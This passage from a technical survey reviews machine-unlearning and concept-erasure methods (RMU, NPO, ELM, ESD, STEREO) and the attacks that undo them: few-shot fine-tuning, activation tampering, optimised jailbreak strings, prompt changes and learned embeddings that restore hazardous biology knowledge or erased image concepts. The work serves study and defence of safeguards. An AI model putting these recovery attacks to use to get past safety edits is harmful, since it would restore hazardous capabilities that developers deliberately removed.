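None of the three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B came close to matching RMU. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, left the biology score at 43.8% and lowered MMLU to 51.2%.

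RMU changed Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score only slightly, but the losses were concentrated in a few subjects. The model's score on the virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, as RMU removed introductory virology knowledge along with hazardous knowledge. Its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%, while its college biology score fell only about five points.

Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training linear probes on the activations of every layer. Because the probes did only slightly better than guessing, they concluded that RMU did not merely hide the information superficially. They then ran an automated search for a string of text that would jailbreak Yi-34B on two hazardous prompts. The search succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps but failed against the unlearned one after 2,500.

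Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, however, restored its score on the cybersecurity questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports this result and says that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it edits only three layers. It argues that a company serving a model from its own computers can always apply unlearning last, after any fine-tuning by customers. That is a fair point for closed models, but it doesn't help once the weights are public. The experiment also doesn't show whether RMU had removed the knowledge or only hidden it, because training on the forget set could have taught the material again.

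### RMU against ordinary refusal training

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning offers anything that ordinary safety training doesn't. They compared three edited versions of Zephyr-7B: the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, and two models they trained themselves, one with direct preference optimization (DPO) and one with negative preference optimization (NPO).

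DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Here the preferred answer to a hazardous question was a refusal and the rejected answer was the correct one, so the DPO model represents ordinary refusal training on the same subjects.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) drops the preferred answer and keeps only the push against the rejected one. Let $r$ be the edited model's probability of giving the unwanted answer, divided by the original model's probability. The loss is

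$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a setting. The older approach, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set and tends to wreck the model, because nothing tells it when to stop. In NPO, the strength of the push is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times that of gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, this is 1 at the start and 0.18 once the answer has become ten times less likely. Łucki and colleagues found that their NPO model still collapsed on such a broad subject, so they added a loss on retain-set material.

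They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights and activations. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and MMLU accuracy before any attack. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions and 58.1% on MMLU.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
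| Reading answers from the middle layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Altering activations as the model runs | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| MMLU, no attack | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

Fine-tuning on ten examples undid 92% of the drop that RMU had caused, and a thousand examples undid the whole drop for every method. The examples came from the biology retain set, which leaves out the papers in the forget set and uses keywords to exclude the hazardous topics. With ten examples, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, or about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. Ten texts on other areas of biology can't plausibly contain those answers, so the fine-tuning must mostly have let the model use knowledge already in its weights.

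A general improvement at answering questions can't explain the gain either, since MMLU moved by less than two points. The retain set is still biology, so a small overlap is possible, but altering the activations changes no weights, and it returned the RMU model to the original score. Łucki and colleagues chose those alterations by comparing the edited model with the original. Without the original, the best score they achieved was 54.6%.

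The automated text search that had failed for Li and colleagues also succeeded after Łucki and colleagues adapted it to RMU. The earlier failure therefore reflects the attack's weakness more than the model's robustness. Standard versions of the attack work poorly on noisy activations, so a method that injects noise can look robust without removing any knowledge.

RMU did better than refusal training with DPO in one test of hidden knowledge. Łucki and colleagues applied the model's final output step to its middle layers to see whether the correct answer had appeared there before later layers suppressed it. They could read the answer from the DPO model 48.2% of the time according to their results table, though their text gives 56%. For the RMU model the figure was 31.8%, which is not far above guessing and agrees with the linear probe results. RMU also preserved general ability much better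 than DPO.

This advantage and RMU's weakness elsewhere probably have the same cause. RMU fills the activations with noise from an early layer onwards, so a probe finds no partly formed answer in them. But the upper layers keep their original weights and work as before once something removes the noise. A probe that reads activations can therefore miss knowledge that is still in the weights.

NPO resisted knowledge recovery better than RMU in every row except the reading of middle layers, and Łucki and colleagues took this as a sign of deeper unlearning. They may be right, but the NPO model had also lost six points on MMLU, so some of its apparent resistance could come from general damage, as with the worst-affected image generators.

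The attacks show that the knowledge behind the test answers survived RMU, but the recovered scores don't mean that the model became a useful assistant. The optimised text could raise the model's multiple-choice accuracy while it still wrote gibberish. When the text did restore normal conversation, the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### Testing on facts that the attacker never sees

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that deals directly with the worry about reteaching. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the resulting weights should be no different, apart from the randomness of training, from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained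 weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure, the condition is that the mutual information between the answer and the final weights is zero:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and unlearn all of them. Then they fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. If the model recovers the held-out facts, its weights must still have contained them.

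They ran this mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for training and 157 for testing in each run. The forget sets were dates of twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping or skill-based questions. They tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent with a retain loss. Unlearning used plain text, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by disrupting one format.

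For all three methods, the recovery rate on facts from the model's original training was at least 88%, with settings that cost no more than 5% of accuracy on the retain set. Deeb and Roger define that rate as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

The abstract calls it 88% of the "pre-unlearning accuracy", which is slightly different, because the original model in the denominator was also fine-tuned. The figure also makes the recovery look somewhat more complete than it was, because it includes points a model could score by guessing and so isn't the share of facts that survived. Suppose the original model scores 60% after fine-tuning. An 88% recovery rate then means a score of 52.8%. A model that had lost everything and guessed would score 25%, for a recovery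 rate of 42%. Counting only the points above guessing, a score of 52.8% is a recovery of about 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

The study also includes a kind of control that was hard to get for image generators, where the nearest equivalent was a small model trained without the digit zero. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and ran the same fine-tuning on a model that had not been trained on any of them. Its best score on the held-out birth years was 31.2%, so the fine-tuning adds little by itself.

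They then taught a model these birthdays before unlearning them. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but for the other two methods it was below 35%, which is close to guessing. Facts added by a short round of fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts from the original training. Unlearning benchmarks that first teach a model fictional material may therefore make a method look more robust than it would be on real hazardous knowledge.

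If training on some of the facts recovers the others, that is strong evidence that the knowledge remains, but a failure to recover them doesn't prove it was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a separate part of the network, so that recovering some wouldn't recover the rest. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so they see no easy way to apply it to an ability such as coding, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

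### Relearning tests and defences since 2025

RMU is still a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports a method that scores lower than RMU on WMDP biology and cybersecurity and slightly higher on MMLU, partly on the same Zephyr-7B model. Other recent work has tried to make unlearning survive further training. TAR includes tampering in the unlearning process and trains the model to resist it. NPO+SAM searches for weights that can change slightly with little effect on what the model has forgotten.

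Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each unlearned model either on the forget set or on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics and sentiment classification. Both weakened the unlearning, but fine-tuning on the forget set weakened it more. TAR and NPO+SAM generally improved resistance to both. NPO resisted fine-tuning on the forget set better than RMU did, while RMU resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks better when measured by multiple-choice accuracy.

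That last result seems to conflict with Łucki and colleagues' finding that RMU was the easiest method to undo with retain-set examples. The studies differ in their models, their settings and what they count as "unrelated". General biology is much closer to hazardous biology than school mathematics is, and it may be close enough to bring the affected layers back into use.

Fan and colleagues also show how a low multiple-choice score can mislead. On one question, NPO and RMU both switched from the right option to the same wrong one, but when asked to answer in its own words, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string. Across the test, a classifier judged that 70% of the original model's free answers contained the correct fact, against 16% for RMU and 2% for NPO. The NPO model had lost much of its ability to write sensible answers about anything, so its lower figure doesn't show better unlearning.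 Quantization did not undo either method on WMDP, and both models still scored close to guessing with weights rounded to four bits.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many training steps it took to push a model above 60% on the WMDP biology questions. At one typical learning rate (the size of each training step), Llama-3.1-8B needed 30 steps with RMU, 40 with NPO, 43 with NPO+SAM and 66 with TAR. TAR lasted 510 steps at the lowest learning rate tested, but failed at all the higher ones. Only a model trained on filtered data lasted longer than the unlearning methods at comparable rates.

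The unedited model started at 48.2% and still needed 20 steps, so this training taught new material as well as recovering old material. RMU therefore delayed an attacker by ten steps, but the step counts don't measure how much knowledge was left.

Rosati and colleagues got much stronger results with their own defence, SpecDef, which leaves a model's answers unchanged but makes the model hard to train. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ gives the same output with $a = 10{,}000$ and $b = 0.0001$ as it does with both equal to 1. But any change to $b$ then has 10,000 times the effect on the output, and the gradient for $b$ is also 10,000 times larger, so an ordinary training step changes the output 100 million times as much and overshoots. SpecDef does something similar to a few layers of a large model.

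Researchers applied SpecDef to a Llama model that had already gone through ELM, an unlearning method descended from image erasure. With SpecDef at a high enough setting, fine-tuning wrecked the model at every learning rate they tried, and its WMDP score stayed below 20%. They counted this as a success because a wrecked model is no use to an attacker. Before the fine-tuning attack, SpecDef barely affected the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks.

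The SpecDef defence also worked on Stable Diffusion. After erasure of nudity with ESD, a detector still found 59 cases in a set of test images. Fine-tuning raised the count to 311, but with SpecDef the count after fine-tuning was zero.

SpecDef removes no knowledge, though, and Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by adding layers, with an overhead that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. The researchers recommend SpecDef against accidental or casual misuse of open models, and conclude that stopping a determined attacker will take a different kind of method.

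## ELM, an image-erasure method applied to language models

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), the unlearning method that Rosati and colleagues combined with SpecDef, comes directly from Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduced ELM and credited ESD as the inspiration. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau worked on both methods. ELM is the clearest case of an image-model method being adapted for language models, so it's a good place to check whether the weakness of image erasure carried over.

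### Two objectives side by side

ESD makes an image $x$ less likely the more plainly it shows the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

ELM does the same to a text $X$, with one addition:

$$P_\theta(X) \propto P_{\theta^*}(X)\left(\frac{P_{\theta^*}(c_+|X)}{P_{\theta^*}(c_-|X)}\right)^{\eta}$$

In both formulas, $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited weights and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. (The ELM paper swaps $\theta$ and $\theta^*$.) The short prefix $c_-$ describes the knowledge to erase, for example by stating that a specialist in bioweapons wrote the text. The prefix $c_+$ attributes the text to a novice instead. $P_{\theta^*}(c_-|X)$ is then the original model's estimate of the probability that a specialist wrote $X$. The edit makes text that reads like a specialist's less likely and text that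 reads like a novice's more likely. If every text looked equally like a novice's work, the numerator would be constant and the formula would match ESD's.

A language model can make these estimates because it assigns a probability to any text after any opening. After the words "Here is a text about biology", a textbook chapter on cells is more probable than a news story about interest rates. Bayes' rule turns this around, from the probability of the text given the prefix to the probability of the prefix given the text. The terms that don't depend on $X$ drop out, which leaves a rule for each next token. Let $p$ be the original model's probability for a token with no prefix, $p_+$ its probability with the novice prefix and $p_-$ its probability with the expert prefix. The target is

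$$p_{\text{target}} \propto p\left(\frac{p_+}{p_-}\right)^{\eta}$$

ESD had to switch to gradients at this stage, but a language model gives the probability of every possible next token, so ELM can multiply and divide those probabilities directly.

Suppose there are only three possible next tokens and $\eta = 1$:

| Token | Original | Novice prefix | Expert prefix | Novice ÷ expert | Original × ratio | Target |
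|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Dividing each product by their total, 1.75, gives the target. The probability of token A, the expert's most likely token, falls from 0.6 to 0.09. With the same numbers, ESD's formula, which has no novice, would give 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, leaving token A quite likely.

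In practice, Gandikota and colleagues set $\eta$ to 500. Token C's ratio is 1.8 times token B's, and 1.8 to the power of 500 is about $10^{127}$, so the formula would put almost all the probability on C, even though the original model gave C only 0.1 and the novice preferred B. At that strength, the target seems closer to whatever an expert would be least likely to say than to a novice's writing. The ELM paper acknowledges that the edited models' text sometimes makes little sense and suggests that the change to the probabilities may be too aggressive.

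### What text needed that images did not

ELM needs real text about the subject, whereas Gandikota and colleagues needed only the name of a concept for ESD. ELM uses 5,000 passages from the WMDP biology forget set and 1,000 from the cybersecurity one, each up to 700 characters long. Training moves the edited model's next-token probabilities on these passages towards the target, using cross-entropy, the kind of loss used in ordinary language-model training.

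ELM probably needs the novice prefix because a language model has no real equivalent of a blank prompt. Blanking an image generator's prompt removes "Van Gogh" from its input. If the expert prefix were simply dropped, a language model would still have the virology passage in its input and would continue it, so the novice prefix is needed to supply a direction to move in.

ELM also has a retain loss, which trains the edited model to match its original probabilities on unrelated text. Without this loss, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell to 23.6%, slightly below random guessing. ESD has no such loss and limits damage to unrelated concepts mainly through the choice of layers to train.

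Smaller language models also needed a fluency loss, which trained them to produce replacement text generated with the modified probabilities. Without it, Zephyr-7B still scored low on the WMDP questions but wrote gibberish about the erased subject. Gandikota and colleagues began each replacement with a sentence calling the topic harmful and proposing something more fun, so the model partly learned to change the subject. When they asked the edited Zephyr-7B about a protein in the Epstein–Barr virus, its answer drifted to computer viruses and the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*.

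An image generator may not need a fluency loss because later denoising steps can still turn an odd intermediate result into some kind of picture, whereas a language model has to continue from every odd token it has already written. But the two largest language models in the study, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, didn't need the loss either. The loss seems to compensate more for a limitation of small models than for something inherent in text.

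Finally, ELM trains low-rank adapters instead of the full weights. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. At rank 4, an adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 32,768 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Gandikota and colleagues put the adapters in layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B because earlier studies had traced factual recall to the early and middle layers, and their own tests supported this. Training those layers in full lowered the biology score a little further, to 25.4%, but reduced the MMLU score to 45.2%.

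### Results on four criteria

Gandikota and colleagues judged an erased model on four criteria:

- Innocence means that the model lacks the target knowledge, according to multiple-choice questions and linear probes.
- Seamlessness means that it still writes fluently when someone asks about the erased subject.
- Specificity means that its other abilities stay intact.
- Robustness means that attacks don't bring the knowledge back.

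The ELM paper measures seamlessness by computing the perplexity of the edited model's answers under another model, Llama 3.1 8B. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, each token was about as hard for Llama to predict as a pick from ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, though repetitive text can also score low.

The table shows results for four of the models. The first three pairs of columns are percentages. The two largest models were trained without the fluency loss.

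| Model | Biology: before | Biology: after | Cybersecurity: before | Cybersecurity: after | MMLU: before | MMLU: after | Perplexity: before | Perplexity: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 | 29.7 | 44.3 | 27.2 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 | 32.2 | 46.7 | 27.2 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 32.7 | 61.8 | 27.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
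| Llama3-70B | 82.4 | 32.1 | 54.8 | 28.0 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

ELM lowered biology scores to near the 25% expected from guessing and reduced MMLU scores by about two points. When random numbers replaced the target, Zephyr-7B still scored 57.9% on biology, so much of the drop depends on the contrast between expert and novice.

On Zephyr-7B, RMU scored within about a point of ELM on all three tests, but its text about the erased subject was less fluent, with a perplexity of 24.8. The paper shows a much wider gap on Llama3-8B-Instruct, where RMU left the biology score at 46.2%, but RMU's settings may explain this. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later applied both methods to the same base model and got 26% with RMU and 24% with ELM, with the same MMLU score.

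At every layer, linear probes on ELM's activations did little better than guessing. The activations were unusually large in the early layers but returned to their normal size by the middle of the network, while RMU's stayed abnormal through the final layers. Gandikota and colleagues took these results as a sign that the concept was gone and that the model's mechanisms for generating text were intact.

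### How the robustness claim held up

The ELM paper's own attacks mostly failed. An automated search for a jailbreaking string found none in over 5,000 steps, though it found one for the original model within 200. Fine-tuning the ELM-edited Zephyr-7B on the forget set raised its biology score only from 29.7% to 42.2%, and the paper concludes that retraining can bring the knowledge back "but it is harder". This claim is more modest than the permanence claimed for ESD. The paper also warns that its metrics could miss surviving knowledge and create a false sense of security.

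ELM did much worse in later tests. Che and colleagues, who included Gandikota, ran eleven attacks on eight unlearning methods. Five attacks changed only the input, and six tampered with the activations or the weights. The best input attack raised ELM's biology score from 24% to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%. The same tampering attacks raised the unedited model's score only from 70% to 71%, so ELM's model can hardly have learned the answers from them. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and they raised scores by more than 30 points for every method that had kept the model usable.

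That study used a Llama model, but *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) used Zephyr-7B, which had seemed hard to retrain after ELM. Fine-tuning for 200 steps restored nearly all of the biology performance removed by ELM, RMU and the paper's own method, K-FADE. The ELM paper doesn't give the learning rate or number of steps for its fine-tuning attack, but these settings matter a lot. Rosati and colleagues found that an ELM-treated Llama model took 120 steps to pass 60% on the biology questions at the lowest learning rate and only 20 at the highest, compared with 93 and 10 for the unedited model. At every learning rate, none of the other unlearning methods they tested allowed the model to pass 60% in fewer steps than ELM did.

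Changing only the prompt, with no further training, can recover knowledge that ELM was meant to erase. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found that this raised the ELM model's biology accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%, while none of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery. Under the changed prompt, linear probes could again read the answers from the model's activations. The earlier probe results therefore held only for ordinary prompts, a serious limitation for a test meant to find hidden knowledge.

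In Fan and colleagues' comparison of twelve methods, 38% of the ELM model's free-form answers contained the correct fact, the highest share of any method and more than twice RMU's. Some of that difference may come from ELM's more fluent output, since a model that produces gibberish can't state a fact it still has. In the same comparison, ELM had almost no resistance to jailbreaks.

So the weakness did carry over from ESD to ELM. ELM's formula defines how likely any text should be, but training enforces it only on a few thousand passages, much as ESD's training covers only the prompt that names the concept. An attacker can look for inputs or small weight changes that either method's training did not cover. Rosati and colleagues tested both methods and found the same pattern. After fine-tuning, an ESD model produced 311 detected cases of nudity, close to the unedited model's 346, and its erased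 Van Gogh style returned within ten passes over the training images.

The objective ELM takes from ESD, the image method, is probably not why the erased knowledge came back so easily, since knowledge erased by RMU, which has a completely different objective, came back almost as easily. It seems likelier that the knowledge returns because these methods use a short round of training that changes only a small part of a finished model. ELM might have done slightly worse than RMU because its edit is small and leaves the later layers working normally, which should make it easier to undo.

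### Back to images, one token at a time

By 2025 the idea was moving back to images. Some newer generators, including Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro, produce a picture as a language model produces a sentence: they predict one visual token after another, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels. *EAR* (2025) adapted concept erasure to this kind of model, and *Obliviate* followed in 2026 with a target that closely resembles ELM's. Let $z(x_{<k}, c)$ be the original model's raw scores for the next visual token, given the tokens so far and the prompt $c$, and let $\varnothing$ be an empty prompt. The target scores are

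$$z_{\text{target}} = z(x_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\big(z(x_{<k}, c) - z(x_{<k}, \varnothing)\big)$$

A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. This is ELM's formula without the novice. If the three tokens had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 without a prompt and 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 with one, the target at $\eta = 1$ would be 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, as calculated earlier.

*Obliviate* reports that a direct translation of ESD failed because it compared two separately generated pictures, one made with the prompt and one without. After a few tokens the pictures differ so much that the difference between their predictions carries little information about the concept. When the target was the Coca-Cola brand, image quality collapsed before the logo disappeared. *Obliviate* therefore computes both predictions from the same half-finished picture. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive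 Models* (2026) adapts ESD to generators that build a picture at successively higher resolutions. It also had to supply tokens from the original model to keep generation from collapsing.

*Obliviate* makes two further changes. It trains on every token of a picture at once. This produced visible erasure within 20 steps, whereas training on single tokens had shown none after 40. It also matches the whole probability distribution instead of a single best token, because many different visual tokens can produce nearly the same patch of a logo.

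On Ring-A-Bell prompts, which are designed to get around erasure, the share of Liquid's images in which a detector found nudity fell from 91.58% to 3.15%, with a small loss of image quality. Detection of the Coca-Cola brand fell from 94.6% to 5.22%. Gore was much harder to erase. Its detection rate fell from 87.65% to 39.06% on Liquid, and only from 94.74% to 77.83% on Janus-Pro. Erasure also worked less well when more objects were erased together. The average detection rate was zero with one or two objects, but 47.56% with five.

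These results resemble the early results for ESD, before anyone had looked for other ways to recover the erased concepts. The Ring-A-Bell prompts are difficult, but nobody optimised them against *Obliviate*'s edited models, and the paper leaves such attacks to future work. Given the record of ESD and ELM, low scores on a fixed set of prompts are weak evidence that the weights no longer encode the nudity or the logo.

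### Telling an image model to forget

A simpler method from language models failed on image models. Language models can often act as if they had forgotten something when the prompt tells them to, with no change to the weights. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this on Stable Diffusion, asking it to forget everything about a subject and then draw that subject. It still drew Van Gogh, and rephrasing the instruction didn't help.

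They traced the failure through the model. Across ten concepts, the instruction reduced the similarity between the encoded prompt and the concept by only 0.045 on average, leaving it about as high as for a prompt that just repeated the concept's name. Deleting the concept's name from the prompt reduced the similarity by 0.241, while deleting words such as "forget" had little effect. In the finished pictures, the average change in similarity was less than 0.001. The network gave some attention to the instruction, but gave the concept almost as much as before.

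This fits how cross-attention works. Every token in the prompt gets a positive share of attention, so the word "forget" can dilute "Van Gogh" a little but doesn't reverse its effect. Negative prompting works better because it subtracts the concept in the guidance formula. On Liquid, negative prompting cut the nudity rate on the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 91.58% to 35.79%.

The experiment is a slightly odd test of forgetting, since the prompt contains both a request for something and an instruction to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues also tried prompts that only requested a picture free of Van Gogh's influence, and the images still showed it. Their finding covers generators with CLIP-style text encoders, and they caution that it may not extend to models that process prompts differently. Even when an instruction works, as it can in a language model, the weights are unchanged, and anyone who controls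 the prompt can leave the instruction out.

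## Testing erased image models with several kinds of probe

Almost every attack on an erased image generator described so far changes the prompt or the vectors that represent it. A concept might also return when the model is given part of an image, such as most of a church, and has to fill in the rest. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested several ways of recovering a concept on the same set of edited models. Their team included Gandikota and Bau, who had worked on ESD, and Pham, Cohen and Hegde, who had broken it.

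### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues describe two ways erasure might work. In avoidance, the edited model can still draw the concept but steers away from it when prompted for it. The probability that the model draws a church falls when the prompt is "church" but stays about the same when there is no prompt. In destruction, the unprompted probability falls too, because the edit has damaged whatever the model uses to draw churches. ESD's derivation started from the unprompted probability, but its training targeted only the prompted one, so one would expect ESD to work by avoidance.

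If an edited model only avoids drawing churches, a different kind of probe should bring one back. The model should still draw other subjects mostly as well as before, and the images that replace churches should vary widely, because the model is falling back on what it draws without guidance. If the edit destroyed the concept, no probe should bring a church back, the model should also get worse at drawing related subjects, and the replacements should tend towards something similar to a church. Destruction is still weaker than removal, because a model's weights may encode something it is very unlikely to draw.

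The study covered seven methods. ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE are ordinary erasure methods, and RECE and STEREO add a search for inputs that bring the concept back. Gradient ascent runs normal training in reverse on 500 images of the concept. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept, then subtracts 1.75 times the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The erased concepts were ten objects and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

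### Learned inputs and half-finished pictures

The figures below are the percentages of images for which a classifier's top prediction was the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on objects that the edit was not meant to affect.

| Method | Object's name | Learned embedding | Searched text prompt | Picture begun by original model, 5 steps | Picture begun by original model, 10 steps | Unrelated objects |
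|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The learned embeddings come from Textual Inversion, the attack that Pham and colleagues had used. These embeddings raised UCE's score from 4.4% to 71.2%, close to the 75.0% that UCE models reached on unerased objects. The searched prompts come from UnlearnDiffAtk, which can use only real tokens and so searches a much smaller space. It recovered less than Textual Inversion did from every erasure method except Task Vector and gradient ascent.

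Textual Inversion trained each vector on 100 images, which again raises the worry that the attack supplies some of the concept. The completion probe needs no such training. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finishes the image with the ordinary prompt. When the original model ran the first ten steps, UCE models produced recognisable objects 62.1% of the time.

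The half-finished picture carries information from the original model, since the early steps fix the rough layout. But a rough layout isn't enough by itself, because gradient ascent started from the same kind of half-finished pictures and completed only 3.2% of them recognisably. Gradient ascent had also damaged the model, which makes it a poor control for UCE. It's a good control for STEREO, because their scores on unrelated objects are nearly the same (52.2% and 52.8%). STEREO still completed 21.2% of the pictures. General damage can't account for that gap, and STEREO seems to have left more of the concept in the model.

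The table also shows that, as predicted, the methods that best resisted the probes caused the most collateral damage. Part of their resistance may come from a reduced ability to draw recognisable objects.

### Inpainting, added noise and what replaces the concept

For the inpainting probe, Lu and colleagues masked the middle of a picture of the erased object and had the model fill it in. Classifier accuracy was 77.7% for the original model and between 61.7% and 69.1% for all seven edited ones, including gradient ascent. These numbers badly overstate how much of the concept survived the editing, because the classifier could recognise the object from the unmasked part of the picture. The mask was 225 pixels a side in a picture of 512 pixels a side, so it hid only about 19% of the area.

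A fairer measure applies CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to the masked area alone. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. Task Vector had resisted learned embeddings about as well as STEREO, but it filled in the masked area noticeably better. Even this score isn't clean evidence that a model retains the concept, since a model can continue a roofline or a patch of fur without representing the building or animal it belongs to.

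The noise probe requires no search or picture. The standard sampler in these tests, DDIM, adds no fresh noise after the start, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the image. Lu and colleagues added noise at every step, in larger amounts than usual, so that generation could reach regions the edited model normally misses. This raised accuracy to 30.7% for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE.

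Some of that increase didn't come from the extra noise. A sampler with the ordinary amount of noise already scored 18.3% for UCE, so the extra noise added less than four points. Lu and colleagues also generated 24 versions of each image and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. Choosing from 24 attempts will itself turn up more churches, so the fair comparison would be the best of 24 ordinary images. Still, the probe sometimes recovered churches from ESD and UCE models where both Textual Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

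The published version of the study added a probe that trains a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents, then uses the classifier's gradient to steer the image towards the concept at each step. With this probe, traces of the concept appeared in images from models that had resisted other probes. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so some of those traces may come from the classifier.

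Lu and colleagues also tracked what the models drew instead as erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the Van Gogh style gradually degraded and shifted to a neighbouring style. ESD abruptly replaced it with a wide range of other pictures. Both patterns fit the predictions, and Lu and colleagues concluded that most existing methods rely on avoidance. However, the distinction between avoidance and destruction isn't sharp, because STEREO looks like destruction when the tester uses learned embeddings and rather less so when the tester supplies ten steps of a picture.

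### Training erasure against attacks

RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO all use attacks during erasure. RECE extends UCE's direct calculation. It computes an embedding that would recover the concept from the edited model, edits the cross-attention layers to block that embedding too, and repeats. AdvUnlearn applies adversarial training, which Pham and colleagues had suggested, to the text encoder. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) describes STEREO as a two-stage loop that searches for inputs that recover the concept and then updates the weights to suppress what the search found.

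Each defence covers the kind of input its search can find. RECE held UnlearnDiffAtk to 7.2% in Lu and colleagues' tests, but a freely learned embedding still recovered 58.2%. STEREO trains against learned embeddings and withstood them, but its search did not include partly generated images. AdvUnlearn's choice to train the text encoder is the most limiting, because the network that generates the image can stay unchanged. Testing only with adversarial prompts would have ranked RECE close to STEREO, while testing only with learned embeddings would have ranked it near ESD-x.

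Results for one concept don't reliably transfer to another either. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against RECE 7.2% of the time on Lu and colleagues' ten objects, but 64% of the time on Van Gogh's style in a later comparison in *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### Concepts that return after harmless fine-tuning

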